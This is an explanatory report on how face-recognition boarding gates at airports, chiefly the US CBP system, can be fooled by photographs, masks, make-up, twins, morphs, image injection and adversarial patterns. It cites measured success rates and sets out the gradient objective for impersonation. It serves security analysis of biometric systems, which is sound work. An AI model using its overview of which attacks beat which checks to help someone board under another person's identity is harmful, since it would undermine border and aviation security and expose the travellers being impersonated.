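# Spoofing and adversarial attacks on face recognition at airport boarding gates

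## How a face-recognition boarding gate decides, and where it can be attacked

At a face-recognition boarding gate, the passenger looks into a camera and software compares the face with photographs that a government or an airline already holds. The gate opens if one of the photographs is similar enough. At some gates this replaces both the boarding pass and the manual passport check. The United States also uses the comparison to record that a foreign visitor has left the country.

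A face-recognition boarding gate can admit someone who has no right to pass or who is using another person's name (a false acceptance), or refuse a passenger who has the right to board (a false rejection). Both errors happen by accident, but people can also cause them deliberately by holding up a photograph, wearing a mask, getting a doctored picture into a passport, or feeding false video into the system behind the camera. Attacks made in front of the camera are called presentation attacks, or spoofing. An adversarial attack, in the narrower sense, uses a pattern computed to push a neural network towards a particular mistake. Which of these attacks can work, and at what point, depends on how the gate reaches its decision.

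US agencies have published enough about their system for an outsider to follow it step by step. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the matching. By October 2026 it was comparing faces on departure at 66 US airports, and on arrival at every US airport with international flights, as McConvey reported in *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (2026). Departure checks covered 32 airports in July 2022, when GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, testified on the programme. These figures don't show how many gates use the system, but a law-firm post from July, EB-5 Insights' *CBP Expands Biometric Exit Controls* (2026), puts it at a "substantial percentage" of international departure gates. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry* (2025), a rule in force since 26 December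 2025, removed the limits that had confined departure checks to pilot programmes, and CBP expects to cover all commercial airports within three to five years. Foreign nationals may be required to have their photograph taken, but US citizens can decline and show a passport. Airports in the United Kingdom are also expanding face recognition, according to Burt's *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all* (2026).

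### From the manifest to the gate signal

Before passengers reach the gate, the airline sends CBP the flight's manifest, and CBP's matching service collects photographs of the people on it from passport and visa applications, immigration files and earlier border inspections. Software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face, and stores the templates in a private cloud as the flight's gallery. *Measurement of Performance in Biometric Exit* (Grother, 2020), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the size of a gallery as hundreds of people and thousands of images. Foreign visitors often have several earlier crossings on file, while a US citizen may have only a passport picture.

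Some passengers with valid tickets are missing from the gallery. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), the fullest public study of boarding by face, gives the usual reasons. A first-time visitor may have no earlier photograph. A recent marriage or a typing error can break the link between the booking and the file, and an old picture may be too poor for the software to use. The gate will refuse these passengers however many times they look into the camera.

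At the gate, a camera takes the live picture. The camera often belongs to the airline or the airport, while CBP sets the technical specifications and supplies the matching. The software first has to find a face in the frame. This step, called face detection, can be difficult in practice. A researcher on the NIST study, visiting airports in June 2019, saw cameras that did not trigger until the passenger had stepped away and come back, and children standing on tiptoe to reach a lens mounted above five feet.

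The live face then becomes a template as well. The neural network that produces templates has learned from a great many photographs to give similar lists of numbers to pictures of one person and dissimilar lists to pictures of different people. No single number in the list need correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of a nose, and a change too slight for a person to notice can sometimes shift the numbers a long way. A common measure of how close two templates *a* and *b* lie is cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

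$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows, so only their direction affects the score. Arrows pointing the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, if templates had two entries instead of hundreds, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

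Commercial matchers may not report a cosine. In the NIST study, equally strict thresholds were about 0.67 for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC and about 2,362 for one from the French company Idemia. A raw score therefore can't be interpreted until it is calibrated. The usual method is to run many searches with the faces of strangers, record the best score each stranger gets, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them would pass. Grother and colleagues had about 72 million such searches for each algorithm and used the 21,575th-highest score as the threshold to let through 3 strangers in 10,000.

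The gate opens if the best-scoring photograph in the gallery clears the threshold. The system then treats the passenger as the person in that photograph, even if the match is wrong. According to Grother's figures, the round trip from camera to cloud and back takes about one second. If nothing clears the threshold, airline staff check the passport and boarding pass by hand, and a CBP team receives a notice on a mobile device. CBP officers do not normally stand at the gate.

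None of these steps checks that the camera is seeing a live face. A good photograph of a passenger produces a good template of that passenger, so the matcher is working correctly if it reports a match. Separate software, called liveness detection, has to judge whether the face is real and undisguised. It can mistake an attack for a genuine face or a genuine passenger for an attack, and making it stricter reduces the first error but tends to increase the second. For this reason, Grother and colleagues suggest that it may suit arrivals better than departures. They also describe it as something a gate has only "if installed and enabled". Whether a particular gate has it matters a great deal for the rest of this report, and passengers cannot tell whether it does.

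### One claimed identity, or everyone on the flight

The process above is one-to-many matching, in which the software compares the live face with every face in the gallery. The passenger claims only to be booked on the flight. At a one-to-one gate, the passenger claims a specific identity by presenting a passport or another identity document, and the software compares the live face with the photograph from that document, which it can read from a passport's chip. The camera units that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses at security checkpoints work this way. CBP also uses one-to-one matching where it has no manifest to build a gallery from, for instance with people who walk across a land border.

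The difference changes the arithmetic of accidental matches. In a one-to-one check a stranger has one photograph to match. In a one-to-many search the stranger has as many chances as there are people in the gallery. If the software compares the face with each of *N* people separately, and a single comparison between two different people produces a false match with probability FMR (the false match rate), then the chance that a stranger matches somebody is

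$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N\approx N\times\text{FMR}$$

where the approximation holds when FMR is small. To keep a stranger's chance at 3 in 10,000 with 420 people in the gallery, single comparisons may go wrong only about once in 1.4 million. With 42,000 people, roughly the number expected at a large airport's security checkpoint in a day, the allowance shrinks to one in 140 million. That is the main reason for building a separate gallery for each flight. Not every algorithm follows the formula. Some adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, so that one threshold serves for all sizes.

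Whether one-to-one gates are safer depends largely on the impostor's goal. A stowaway only needs to match someone on the flight, so a large gallery helps. An impostor who wants to pass as a particular traveller is less likely to succeed by chance, because the search must return that traveller and no one else. For this reason, Grother and colleagues rate a search without any identity claim as more secure against a stand-in who makes no effort at disguise. They also point out that paper boarding is a weak baseline. A stowaway can find or steal a boarding pass, and airline staff may give only a cursory glance to a stand-in who carries someone else's passport.

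At a one-to-one gate, an attacker needs both an acceptable document and an acceptable face. A one-to-many gate drops the document check. Grother describes paperless boarding as authentication by a single factor, the face. Where the face has replaced both passport and boarding pass, an attacker who fools the camera passes the only automatic check, and only staff could still notice the deception.

### How often the gate errs when nobody attacks it

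Two error rates describe a one-to-many gate. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches on people in the gallery in which the top candidate is the wrong person, or is the right person with a score below the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches on people not in the gallery that return any match. Raising the threshold lowers FPIR and raises FNIR. An operator chooses an acceptable FPIR and sets the threshold to achieve it, which also determines the FNIR.

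Grother and colleagues measured both error rates by simulating departures. They used photographs that CBP cameras took of travellers entering and leaving the United States, with the departure photographs dating from 2018 and early 2019. From the entry photographs they built 567 galleries of 420 people each, about as many as a large twin-aisle jet carries. They filled each gallery with people whose travel documents came from one region of the world, because passengers on real flights tend to share a region and because similar-looking people are harder to tell apart. Then they searched every gallery with the same pool of roughly 130,000 departure photographs. At most 420 people in the pool belonged to any one gallery, and their searches gave the FNIR. Searches for everyone else in the pool gave the FPIR, which was fixed at 0.0003, or 1 in 3,333.

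NIST ran 29 algorithms. With a single entry photograph per passenger, the best of them boarded 428 of the 567 flights without a false negative. With several photographs per passenger, about six on average, the best result was 545 flights. In its summary, NIST reported that with a single photograph, at least 99.87% of travellers could board after presenting themselves once to the camera.

| Algorithm (date submitted) | Flights with no miss, one photo each | Flights with no miss, several photos each | Passengers missed, one photo | Passengers missed, several photos | Passengers missed, one photo, gallery of 42,000 |
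|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-10 (February 2021) | 428 | 545 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.61% |
| Idemia-8 (March 2021) | 422 | 536 | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.49% |
| CloudWalk (February 2021) | 393 | 528 | 0.18% | 0.03% | 0.43% |
| NEC-3 (October 2018) | 66 | 111 | 1.29% | 0.99% | 1.78% |

NEC-3, in the last row, missed about ten times as many passengers as the leading algorithm. It was one of NEC's two most accurate entries in the study, with results very close to those of the other, NEC-2. The US exit system was running an NEC algorithm when Grother described it in 2020. However, NIST could not say whether NEC-3 or any other prototype had ever gone into service, and NEC has presumably improved since, so the row does not measure the accuracy of real gates in 2021, let alone in 2026. Within the experiment, the choice of algorithm mattered more than anything else, including a hundredfold increase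 in the size of the gallery.

The 567 simulated flights were also not independent trials. They had 238,140 seats in total, but the data included only 122,387 people with both an entry and a departure photograph, which means many people must have been on more than one flight. A person with one bad photograph could cause problems on several flights. This doesn't undermine the comparison between algorithms, but it is a reason not to treat 428 out of 567 as the probability that a real flight will board without a problem.

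There are other reasons, some with the opposite effect. The study had no passport or visa pictures and used poorer ones from arrivals halls, whereas a real gallery may hold better ones. Cameras have probably improved since 2019. On the other hand, airline staff at real gates sometimes steer very tall or short passengers and families with children away from the camera, which removes difficult cases from the data. FNIR also counts searches rather than people, so it leaves out anyone the camera failed to photograph and includes a miss for a passenger who gets through on the second try.

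FPIR counts only searches by people who are not in the gallery. At an FPIR of 1 in 3,333, an average of 3,333 people with no place on the flight would have to try the gate before it admitted one. If one lost traveller per flight tries the wrong gate, the expected rate is one false acceptance in 3,333 flights. Grother and colleagues instead divide 3,333 by the 420 seats of a flight and write that "a mismatch would occur once during the boarding of about eight flights". Their figure does not describe a normal queue, because almost everybody in one is in the gallery.

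A passenger's face may also match the photograph of one of the other 419 passengers. This happens in perhaps 3 of every 10,000 searches, and possibly more often, since people on one flight tend to resemble one another more than the strangers in the simulation resembled the people in its galleries. But the gate acts only on the top candidate, and the passenger's own photograph will normally score higher. The gate mixes up two passengers only if the wrong photograph scores above the threshold and the right one scores lower than the wrong one in the same search. Such a mix-up counts towards FNIR, and in 2021 the testing standards had no separate rate for it.

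Both kinds of mistake have occurred without anyone trying to deceive the system. During the same visits to five airports in June 2019, the NIST author saw passengers matched to other passengers on their flight, and saw a camera capture airline staff in the background and match them to people on the manifest.

An FPIR of 0.0003 is also an average over very different groups. All the algorithms had higher false positive rates for women than for men, typically two or three times higher, and the rates for Asian women were commonly ten times those for European men. For one algorithm, the rate among Asian women was near 0.003. A casual impostor's chances therefore depend on who the impostor is and who is on the flight, and a single threshold does not protect every passenger's identity equally well.

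The authors say that how strict the threshold should be is a policy question. They give 1 in 10,000 as a conventional value for access control, which is three times stricter than the one they used. Operators can go lower, and several algorithms would lose little accuracy. But the authors expect that impostors will then stop relying on luck and turn to masks or other active methods. FPIR measures only how often impostors succeed with their own faces.

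### What tests with real cameras add

The simulation used existing photographs, so it did not test the effect of the camera. Grother told NIST's press office that cameras are "an influential variable" and recommended that airlines and immigration authorities test their own. DHS has done some of this testing at its Maryland Test Facility, where volunteers walk through mock-ups of airport checks. On 17 January 2025, it published results for eight of its 14 uses of face recognition and face capture. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition* lists departure by air as one of them.

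In the DHS tests, systems in full operation worked more than 99% of the time on average, across several kinds of check and not only boarding gates. At that rate, staff would have to deal with up to four people on a flight of 420. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* reports that match rates for some of CBP's uses differed slightly by skin tone, race and age, and that the lowest rate for any group was 97%. DHS had designed the tests to detect differences of five percentage points or more, so it could not tell whether these smaller gaps were real.

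The TSA's one-to-one checkpoint units performed best, exceeding 99% for both capture and matching across demographic groups. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the tests took place in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers. A TSA prototype for a document-free lane also matched faces well, but the software that first had to find a face in the picture succeeded only 88% to 97% of the time, depending on skin tone, race, gender and age. The TSA added a step, lasting two or three seconds, in which an officer takes the photograph by hand. A system with an excellent matcher can therefore still fail one passenger in ten at the face-finding stage, which a test like NIST's does not cover.

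Capture was a weak point at real gates as well. US legislation from 2007 calls for verifying 97% of travellers' exits, and almost every algorithm in the NIST study could do that when given photographs. GAO found in 2022 that CBP's departure checks had exceeded their accuracy goals but had missed a separate goal of photographing 97% of travellers. CBP was dropping that goal, saying that airlines take part voluntarily and that it lacked the staff to monitor every gate. In the 2025 rule, DHS cites an internal analysis with a match rate above 98%, but this kind of rate excludes passengers whom staff let through on paper documents, because their faces never reach the matcher.

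All these percentages come from people who wanted the gate to recognise them, or at least did nothing to prevent it. Grother and colleagues allow that a few of their departure photographs might show undetected attacks, but think the number is very small. A gate with low error rates among honest passengers may resist attacks well or not at all. A matcher that tolerates poor lighting, ageing and odd angles may even be more likely to accept a mediocre mask, though these tests did not measure that.

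### Where an attack can enter

An attacker can interfere with the gate's decision at four points, and each of them exposes a different assumption.

The camera is the most obvious point of attack. The gate processes whatever is in front of the lens as the traveller's own face. Airline staff are nearby, but their job is to board the aircraft quickly, and the border agency is usually elsewhere. To pass as a particular traveller, an attacker at the camera has to get past liveness detection, if there is any, and also match that traveller's photograph. Avoiding recognition is technically easier but often less useful at a boarding gate, because someone whose face matches no photograph is sent to a manual document check.

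Every comparison at the gate relies on the reference photo showing only one person, and the right one. A morph, an image blended from two faces, violates this condition months or years before the flight. The person at the gate can then present a real, undisguised face, with no sign of spoofing for a liveness detector to catch. NIST's simulation could not have detected this attack because it used border-camera photos rather than passport photos, whereas CBP's galleries contain both. Grother and colleagues see the risk as growing and say the remedy is for officials to take the reference photo themselves, live, as they do at passport control desks.

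Enrolment links a face to a name. An attacker who gets a face registered under another person's name does not need to fool the camera on the day of travel, because the system will correctly match the face to a record with the wrong name. In the US system, most enrolment happens far from the airport, in passport and visa offices, so the gate depends on how carefully those offices checked identities.

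The data link is the path from the lens to the matcher. CBP requires a secure, encrypted connection between each camera and its cloud service, which protects the image from tampering in transit. But encryption does not verify that the image came from a lens. In an injection attack, the attacker inserts a false image before encryption, and the connection delivers it unaltered.

The table lists the main classes of attack by point of entry. FPIR measures only the first row, which is the baseline.

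| Attack class | Point of entry | Principle | Error it aims to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attempt with the attacker's own face | Camera | Hope for a chance resemblance to someone in the gallery | False acceptance under any identity |
| Photograph, screen, mask or make-up used for impersonation | Camera | Present a likeness of a chosen traveller | False acceptance under that traveller's identity |
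| Disguise used for evasion | Camera | Move the live template away from the attacker's own reference photo | A missed match with the attacker's true identity |
| Adversarial pattern, worn or projected | Camera | Push the neural network towards a chosen mistake | False acceptance, or a missed match |
| Adversarial change to a stored image | Reference photo | Alter the picture so that its template shifts while it looks normal to a person | False acceptance, or a missed match |
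| Morph | Reference photo, usually by way of a passport application | Blend two faces so that both people match one document | False acceptance of the second person |
| Registration under a false identity | Enrolment | Tie the attacker's real face to another person's name | False acceptance at every later check |
| Injection of a false image or video | Data link | Replace the camera's picture before it reaches the matcher | False acceptance, with the real camera bypassed |

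## Impersonation with photographs, screens, masks and make-up

A face matcher measures how similar two faces are, regardless of whether either is real. To recognise a person across different cameras and lighting, it has to disregard slightly wrong colours, mild blur and flat lighting, which also account for much of the difference between a decent print and a living face. An ordinary camera doesn't record depth, so the matcher compares two flat pictures whether the camera was pointed at a passenger or at a photograph of one.

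In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June, Grother (2026) describes spoofing as maximising the similarity score to impersonate someone else. An attacker can easily find a picture of the target because faces, unlike fingerprints and irises, appear on social media, on company websites and in other people's wedding pictures. In the boarding study, Grother and colleagues blame active attacks such as masks on missing or poor liveness detection, writing that such attacks "are not the fault of the recognition algorithm per-se".

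### Photographs and screens

A printed photograph reproduces nearly everything the matcher uses, including the shapes of facial features, the distances between them and the shading around them. It lacks depth and movement, and it has edges and a paper surface. A video on a screen adds blinking and changes of expression, but the face is still flat, and the screen's pixel grid can leave wavy interference patterns in the camera's image. Liveness detectors use these flaws much more than matchers do.

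*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests in which matchers, with a few exceptions, accepted over 90% of prints and screen replays as the person depicted. One notable exception was an algorithm that also rejected many genuine users. This suggests that matchers that are better at recognising people are also easier to spoof.

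One experiment used T-shirts with a face printed on them, which border authorities had already identified as a possible means of attack. Eight people wore 100 different shirts in 1,608 recordings. Three face detection programs found the printed face more than 99% of the time on average. In most poses they also found the wearer's own face, so a real system might well have compared that one instead. When two face recognition systems were given the printed face, they accepted it as the target about 99% of the time. Any member of staff would notice a face at chest height, but the matcher normally works on a picture cropped to the face, without the body.

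*Ghost Attack* (2026) provides newer evidence on screens, although its main subject is a different kind of attack. The researchers needed pictures of genuine users for comparison and, instead of recruiting people, photographed existing face images on a laptop screen. Matchers accepted these photographs at high rates, but with thresholds that would let through 1% or 5% of strangers, far laxer than a gate's. Liveness detectors flagged fewer than 6.67% of them as fakes, so they missed more than nine in ten screen replays. The researchers instead treat this figure as a low false-alarm rate that justifies their shortcut. The sample may have been very small, since 6.67% is one in fifteen.

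The OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents, reports that the consumer group Which? could use a printed photo to unlock 64% of the Android phones it had tested since 2022. This shows how often manufacturers sell phones whose face recognition lacks an effective liveness check, but not how often airport gates lack one.

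### Masks

A printed mask worn over the face adds relief and movement to a photograph. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) had 25 people wear 28 stretchable masks printed with other people's faces. The cloth carries the target's colouring and features, and the wearer's head gives it depth. Because the cloth has no shape of its own and the nose and cheekbones underneath belong to the wearer, the researchers' claim that the masks preserve the target's three-dimensional shape can't be quite right. When volunteers wore the masks on the back of the head, hair and the missing contours distorted the printed face. The experiments tested liveness detectors, not matchers, so they don't show how often such a mask would match its target.

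A rigid mask modelled on a particular person reproduces the shape of the face as well as its colours. It differs from a real face mainly in movement and in the physical properties of skin. In the older tests that Ibsen and colleagues review, most matchers accepted more than 78% of three-dimensional masks, and the lowest acceptance rate was 65.7%.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, tested realistic masks on complete phones and tablets. A user enrolled with their own face, and then another person wearing a mask of that user tried to unlock the device. The researchers made 30 attempts on each device, using three models from each of four manufacturers. Masks unlocked the devices in 37%, 63%, 73% and 83% of attempts for the four manufacturers. Flat pictures failed on all the devices. The devices evidently had some defence against photographs, but the masks got past it and also matched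 the enrolled user.

The same masks succeeded 56% to 96% of the time against four open-source matchers. Flat pictures fooled only two of the four, which is surprising because other studies report success rates above 90%. A matcher using an ordinary camera can't detect that a picture is flat, so poorer pictures or stricter thresholds are the more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that making a custom mask for every volunteer is too expensive and laborious for large datasets. Thirty attempts with one mask provide good evidence about that mask but weaker evidence about masks in general.

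Flexible silicone masks move with the wearer's face and can look like skin, so they convince people, but they have not always got past face matchers. Ibsen and colleagues cite a test of custom silicone masks of eight people on two commercial systems. With a threshold that one stranger in 1,000 would pass, 28.2% of the mask attacks succeeded in the worst case. With a threshold ten times stricter, the systems stopped them. One possible reason soft masks succeeded less often than rigid ones is that they partly take on the wearer's bone structure, though the difference may also come from the matchers or the workmanship. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on the older figure.

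### Make-up

Make-up can copy the target's colouring and eyebrows, and shading can suggest a different nose or jaw, but neither changes the bones or the spacing of the features. The newest available match rates come from *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020), which tested high-quality impersonations. Comparisons between two pictures of the same person scored 0.945 on average, and comparisons between strangers scored 0.057. Make-up attacks averaged 0.168, about an eighth of the way from the strangers' average to the same-person average.

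The best of them reached 0.837, however, and one success is enough. At a threshold that one stranger in 10,000 would pass, 2.1% of the attacks matched, about 200 times the chance rate. The published percentages are consistent with 428 attempts, of which 9 succeeded at this threshold and 73 at the loosest.

### Twins and lookalikes

An identical twin can impersonate a traveller without a disguise, and a liveness detector won't catch the twin because the face is real. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, ran NIST's largest test of algorithms on twins, using 5,938 images of 698 pairs. At a threshold that accepted one in 10,000 comparisons between unrelated people of the same sex, five leading algorithms accepted at least 99.5% of comparisons between identical twins. They accepted 78% to 85% of comparisons between fraternal twins of the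 same sex, and 3% to 16% between fraternal twins of different sexes. Algorithms had become more accurate in general but no better at telling twins apart. The few that did distinguish identical twins also failed to match two pictures of the same person.

Some of the pictures came from a festival for twins, where siblings often coordinate hair and clothes. The test compared festival pictures taken on the same day, whereas a reference photo at a gate may be years old, which could lower the rates somewhat. Older twins scored lower in the test, though still above the threshold.

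In *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve matchers on 21,120 pairs of images from 80 sets of celebrity twins. Half the pairs showed one person twice and half showed both siblings. The matchers sorted 73% to 77% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had set the threshold using other twins, which suits it to telling twins apart and makes the results look more encouraging than NIST's. NIST set its threshold using unrelated people, as a gate operator would. Zang and colleagues note that one matcher could be 75% accurate on their test and still accept 99% of twins on NIST's.

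The researchers also asked why matchers miss differences that people can see. In 43 of the 80 sets of twins, one twin has a mole, freckle or scar that distinguishes them. The researchers edited such marks out of the pictures for three sets and found that the templates hardly changed. Twins are rare in training data, so training does little to teach the network such details. Developers also commonly mirror the training images, so a mark on the left cheek appears on the right half the time. Training one matcher without mirroring brought its accuracy to 78.6%, but the gain was not statistically significant. People do use these marks. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, 25 viewers judged 93% of pairs correctly, though they had unlimited time, which gate staff do not.

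According to Grother's 2026 figures, 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, so a flight of 420 people drawn from that population would carry about three. If two of them are each other's twin and travelling together, both reference photos will probably score above the match threshold for either face, and the gate will record whichever scores higher.

There is less evidence on unrelated lookalikes. Zang and colleagues cite a study that searched for strangers as similar as twins and found them "quite rare" in its data. But an impostor would not pick a stand-in at random, and none of these studies measures how often a deliberately chosen lookalike succeeds. An impostor would most obviously look among relatives. Fraternal twins are no closer genetically than other siblings, so same-sex siblings probably match far more often than strangers do, though less often than twins, who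 are the same age.

### How much a strict threshold helps

The table shows the share of attempts accepted as the target at each threshold setting. Each column heading gives the share of comparisons between strangers that the threshold would accept. A dash means there is no figure for that setting.

| Likeness | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up (*Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*) | 17.1% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 0% |
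| Silicone masks of eight people (reviewed by Ibsen and colleagues) | – | 28.2% | Stopped | – |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex (Hanaoka and colleagues) | – | – | 78–85% | – |
| Identical twins (Hanaoka and colleagues) | – | – | 99.5–99.6% | – |

A one-to-many gate with 420 people in its gallery has to be stricter than any of these settings, because it can allow only one false match in about 1.4 million comparisons, or 0.00007%. Make-up and the older silicone masks would probably fail there. But a sharp photograph of the right person scores about as high as that person would, so any threshold that stopped it would stop passengers too. Hanaoka and colleagues make the same point about twins, writing that raising the threshold enough to separate them would push false rejections to "operationally useless levels".

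### Passing the detector and matching the target

Where a gate has liveness detection, testing standards measure an impostor's success by the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attempts that both pass the detector and match the intended person:

$$\text{IAPAR}=P(\text{passes detector})\times P(\text{matches target}\mid\text{passes detector})$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of attempts with some mask get past the detector, and that 60% of those match the target. Then 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, so 3% of attempts succeed. If the attacker can make three attempts and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

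$$1-(1-0.03)^3\approx 0.087$$

or about 8.7%.

The 8.7% chance is calculated as if the three attempts were independent, which is generous to the attacker because the same mask in front of the same camera will tend to fail for the same reason each time. In the extreme case where three masks in every hundred always work and the other 97 never do, the chance is still 3% after three attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, could do better than 8.7%. At a staffed gate there may be no third attempt, since a refused passenger normally goes to a manual check.

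A match rate alone can mislead, because an impostor has to get past both the detector and the matcher. A photograph matches almost perfectly, but it is flat, which can give it away to a detector. Make-up should be harder to detect because it is worn on a living, moving face, but it seldom produces a match. An identical twin can easily pass both checks. Several of the figures that Ibsen and colleagues review are labelled IAPAR, but the studies measured how vulnerable matchers were, so they show what would happen at a gate with no working detector. A working detector would make the T-shirts less effective. The best of five general detection methods missed about one shirt in eight when set so that it also flagged one genuine user in eight. If the shirts it missed matched at the usual 99%, about 12% of attempts would succeed.

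### Any passenger, or one in particular

A stowaway at a one-to-many gate can imitate whichever of several hundred passengers is easiest to copy, but first has to find out who is booked. Even a flawless mask of somebody who isn't in the gallery has the same chance of matching someone in it as any stranger's face, about 1 in 3,333 at the threshold NIST used. The impersonated passenger will probably also turn up, and the system's logs may show one person boarding twice.

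Instead of impersonating a specific person, a stowaway might use a face that resembles many people at once. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, computed such faces and achieved a success rate up to 9.5 times the chance level within 30 tries. The chance level at that threshold was so low, however, that the success rate was still at most about 0.3%.

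Other impostors need to pass as one particular person. Grother and colleagues give the example of a foreign visitor who wants to overstay a visa and sends a confederate to the airport, so that the records show the visitor leaving. An undisguised confederate would rarely match, but they judge that a mask would make the attempt "much more successful". The masked face would have to score above the match threshold, and higher against the visitor's photograph than against anyone else's. If the gallery holds several photographs of the visitor, the mask needs to resemble only one of them closely. Extra photographs help honest passengers avoid being refused, but they probably also help the impostor a little.

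A cruder likeness may pass at a one-to-one gate, because the operator can set a looser threshold when the system makes only one comparison. However, the impostor also needs the target's passport.

Grother and colleagues expect that a confederate whom the gate refuses could also get around the camera by appealing to the airline's staff, who would look at the papers and probably let the person board.

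### Kneron's claim about Schiphol

In December 2019 Kneron, an artificial-intelligence company based in San Diego, announced that it had fooled face recognition systems in shops, at railway stations and at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, Fortune, 2019) reports that the team needed only a photo on a phone screen at Schiphol's "self-boarding terminal". *Paper Masks Are Fooling Facial Recognition Software* (Holmes, Business Insider) says the team used a printed mask at a passport-control gate.

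Those would be different attacks on different machines. Dutch border gates compare the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport's chip, so a tester posing as someone else would also have needed that person's passport. There had also been trials of face boarding at Schiphol. The airport announced one with the airline KLM at a single gate, and NL Times' *Schiphol again experiments with boarding with facial recognition tech* (2019) describes another with Cathay Pacific that February. Kneron may have tested one of these boarding systems, or "self-boarding terminal" may be a loose name for a passport gate. Kneron may also have run both tests, with each reporter describing one.

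Other coverage doesn't settle the question. Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics use grows in Beijing, Rome, San Fran, Tokyo and Delhi* repeats the phone version and credits Fortune. The Inquirer's *Facial recognition tech fooled by masks and photos* also gives the phone version and adds that Kneron shared a video of its tests. Neither Roberts nor Holmes says how many attempts the team made at Schiphol or whose face it used.

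Kneron had a commercial interest in the result. It was developing its own face recognition software, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) lists it among the new entrants in February 2020. Kneron said its software had passed the printed-mask test, and its chief executive accused other firms of "taking shortcuts at the expense of security". In the month after the story spread, the company announced $73 million in new investment. This commercial interest does not make the claim false. Kneron also reported that it could not fool Apple's Face ID or Huawei's system, although those failures supported its argument that better technology was available.

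Schiphol did not respond to Roberts's request for comment, and neither Holmes nor Biometric Update reports a reply. According to a Dutch government memorandum published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's portal for official documents, the border gates check for a living person to stop masks and printed photographs. The memorandum does not specify whether the machine Kneron tried had such a check in 2019.

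The claim is plausible, because a photo on a phone is enough to beat a matcher that has no liveness detection. But the evidence is a demonstration of unknown size, run by an interested party on a machine that nobody has clearly identified. Holmes adds that guards supervising the security checkpoints had given permission for the tests there, so those tests did not show whether the guards, who are the people most likely to notice a mask, would have done so.

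### The silicone mask on an Air Canada flight

The best-known passenger to board in a mask did not have to fool face-matching software. On 29 October 2010, a man in his early twenties boarded Air Canada flight AC018 from Hong Kong to Vancouver disguised as an elderly white man, in a silicone mask that covered his head and neck. CP24 reported that CNN had obtained an internal Canada Border Services Agency alert with before-and-after photographs. Arab News quotes the alert, which describes an old man with "young-looking hands" who went into the washroom during the flight and came out looking decades younger.

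A young man disguised as an elderly white man boarded an Air Canada flight after little checking by staff. *Young man boards Air Canada flight wearing disguise* (CityNews, 2010) reports that gate staff noticed his hands but did not ask for photo identification, and that he showed them a boarding pass and a frequent-flyer card. According to *Young Chinese boarded Air Canada plane dressed as elderly white man* (Maclean's), he had swapped boarding passes with a man in his fifties, apparently after passing through security.

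To pass a face-recognition gate, his mask would have had to match the photograph of someone booked on the flight. If it showed a generic old man rather than the man whose boarding pass he carried, the gate would almost certainly have rejected him, and airline staff would have checked him manually.

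## Adversarial patterns that are worn, projected or added to images

An adversarial pattern doesn't have to resemble anyone, unlike a photograph or mask, which works because it resembles the person it depicts. An attacker uses a neural network to search for the changes to a picture that move the face's template furthest in the direction the attacker wants. The result may look like garish spectacle frames or stripes of face paint, or like an ordinary photograph if the attacker can edit the image file directly.

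### How small changes move a template

The network turns pixel values into a template through a long chain of arithmetic. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how much a similarity score would rise or fall if one pixel value went up slightly. Call this slope $g_i$ for pixel value $i$. If the attacker changes each value by a small amount $\delta_i$, the score changes by roughly

$$\Delta s\approx\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

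A face picture of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 values. Suppose that raising any one value by a single brightness step, out of 256, moves the score by 0.00001, up for some values and down for others. Changing every value by one step, each in the helpful direction, then moves the score by about 0.38, which could be enough to cross a threshold. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.002. In practice, the effect differs between values and shifts as the picture changes, so attackers take many small steps and recalculate after each one.

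The attacker also has to decide which score to change. If $f$ is the network, $x^*$ the altered face and $r$ a reference photo, the two objectives are

$$\text{impersonation: }\max\ \text{similarity}\big(f(x^*),f(r_{\text{target}})\big)\qquad\text{evasion: }\min\ \text{similarity}\big(f(x^*),f(r_{\text{own}})\big)$$

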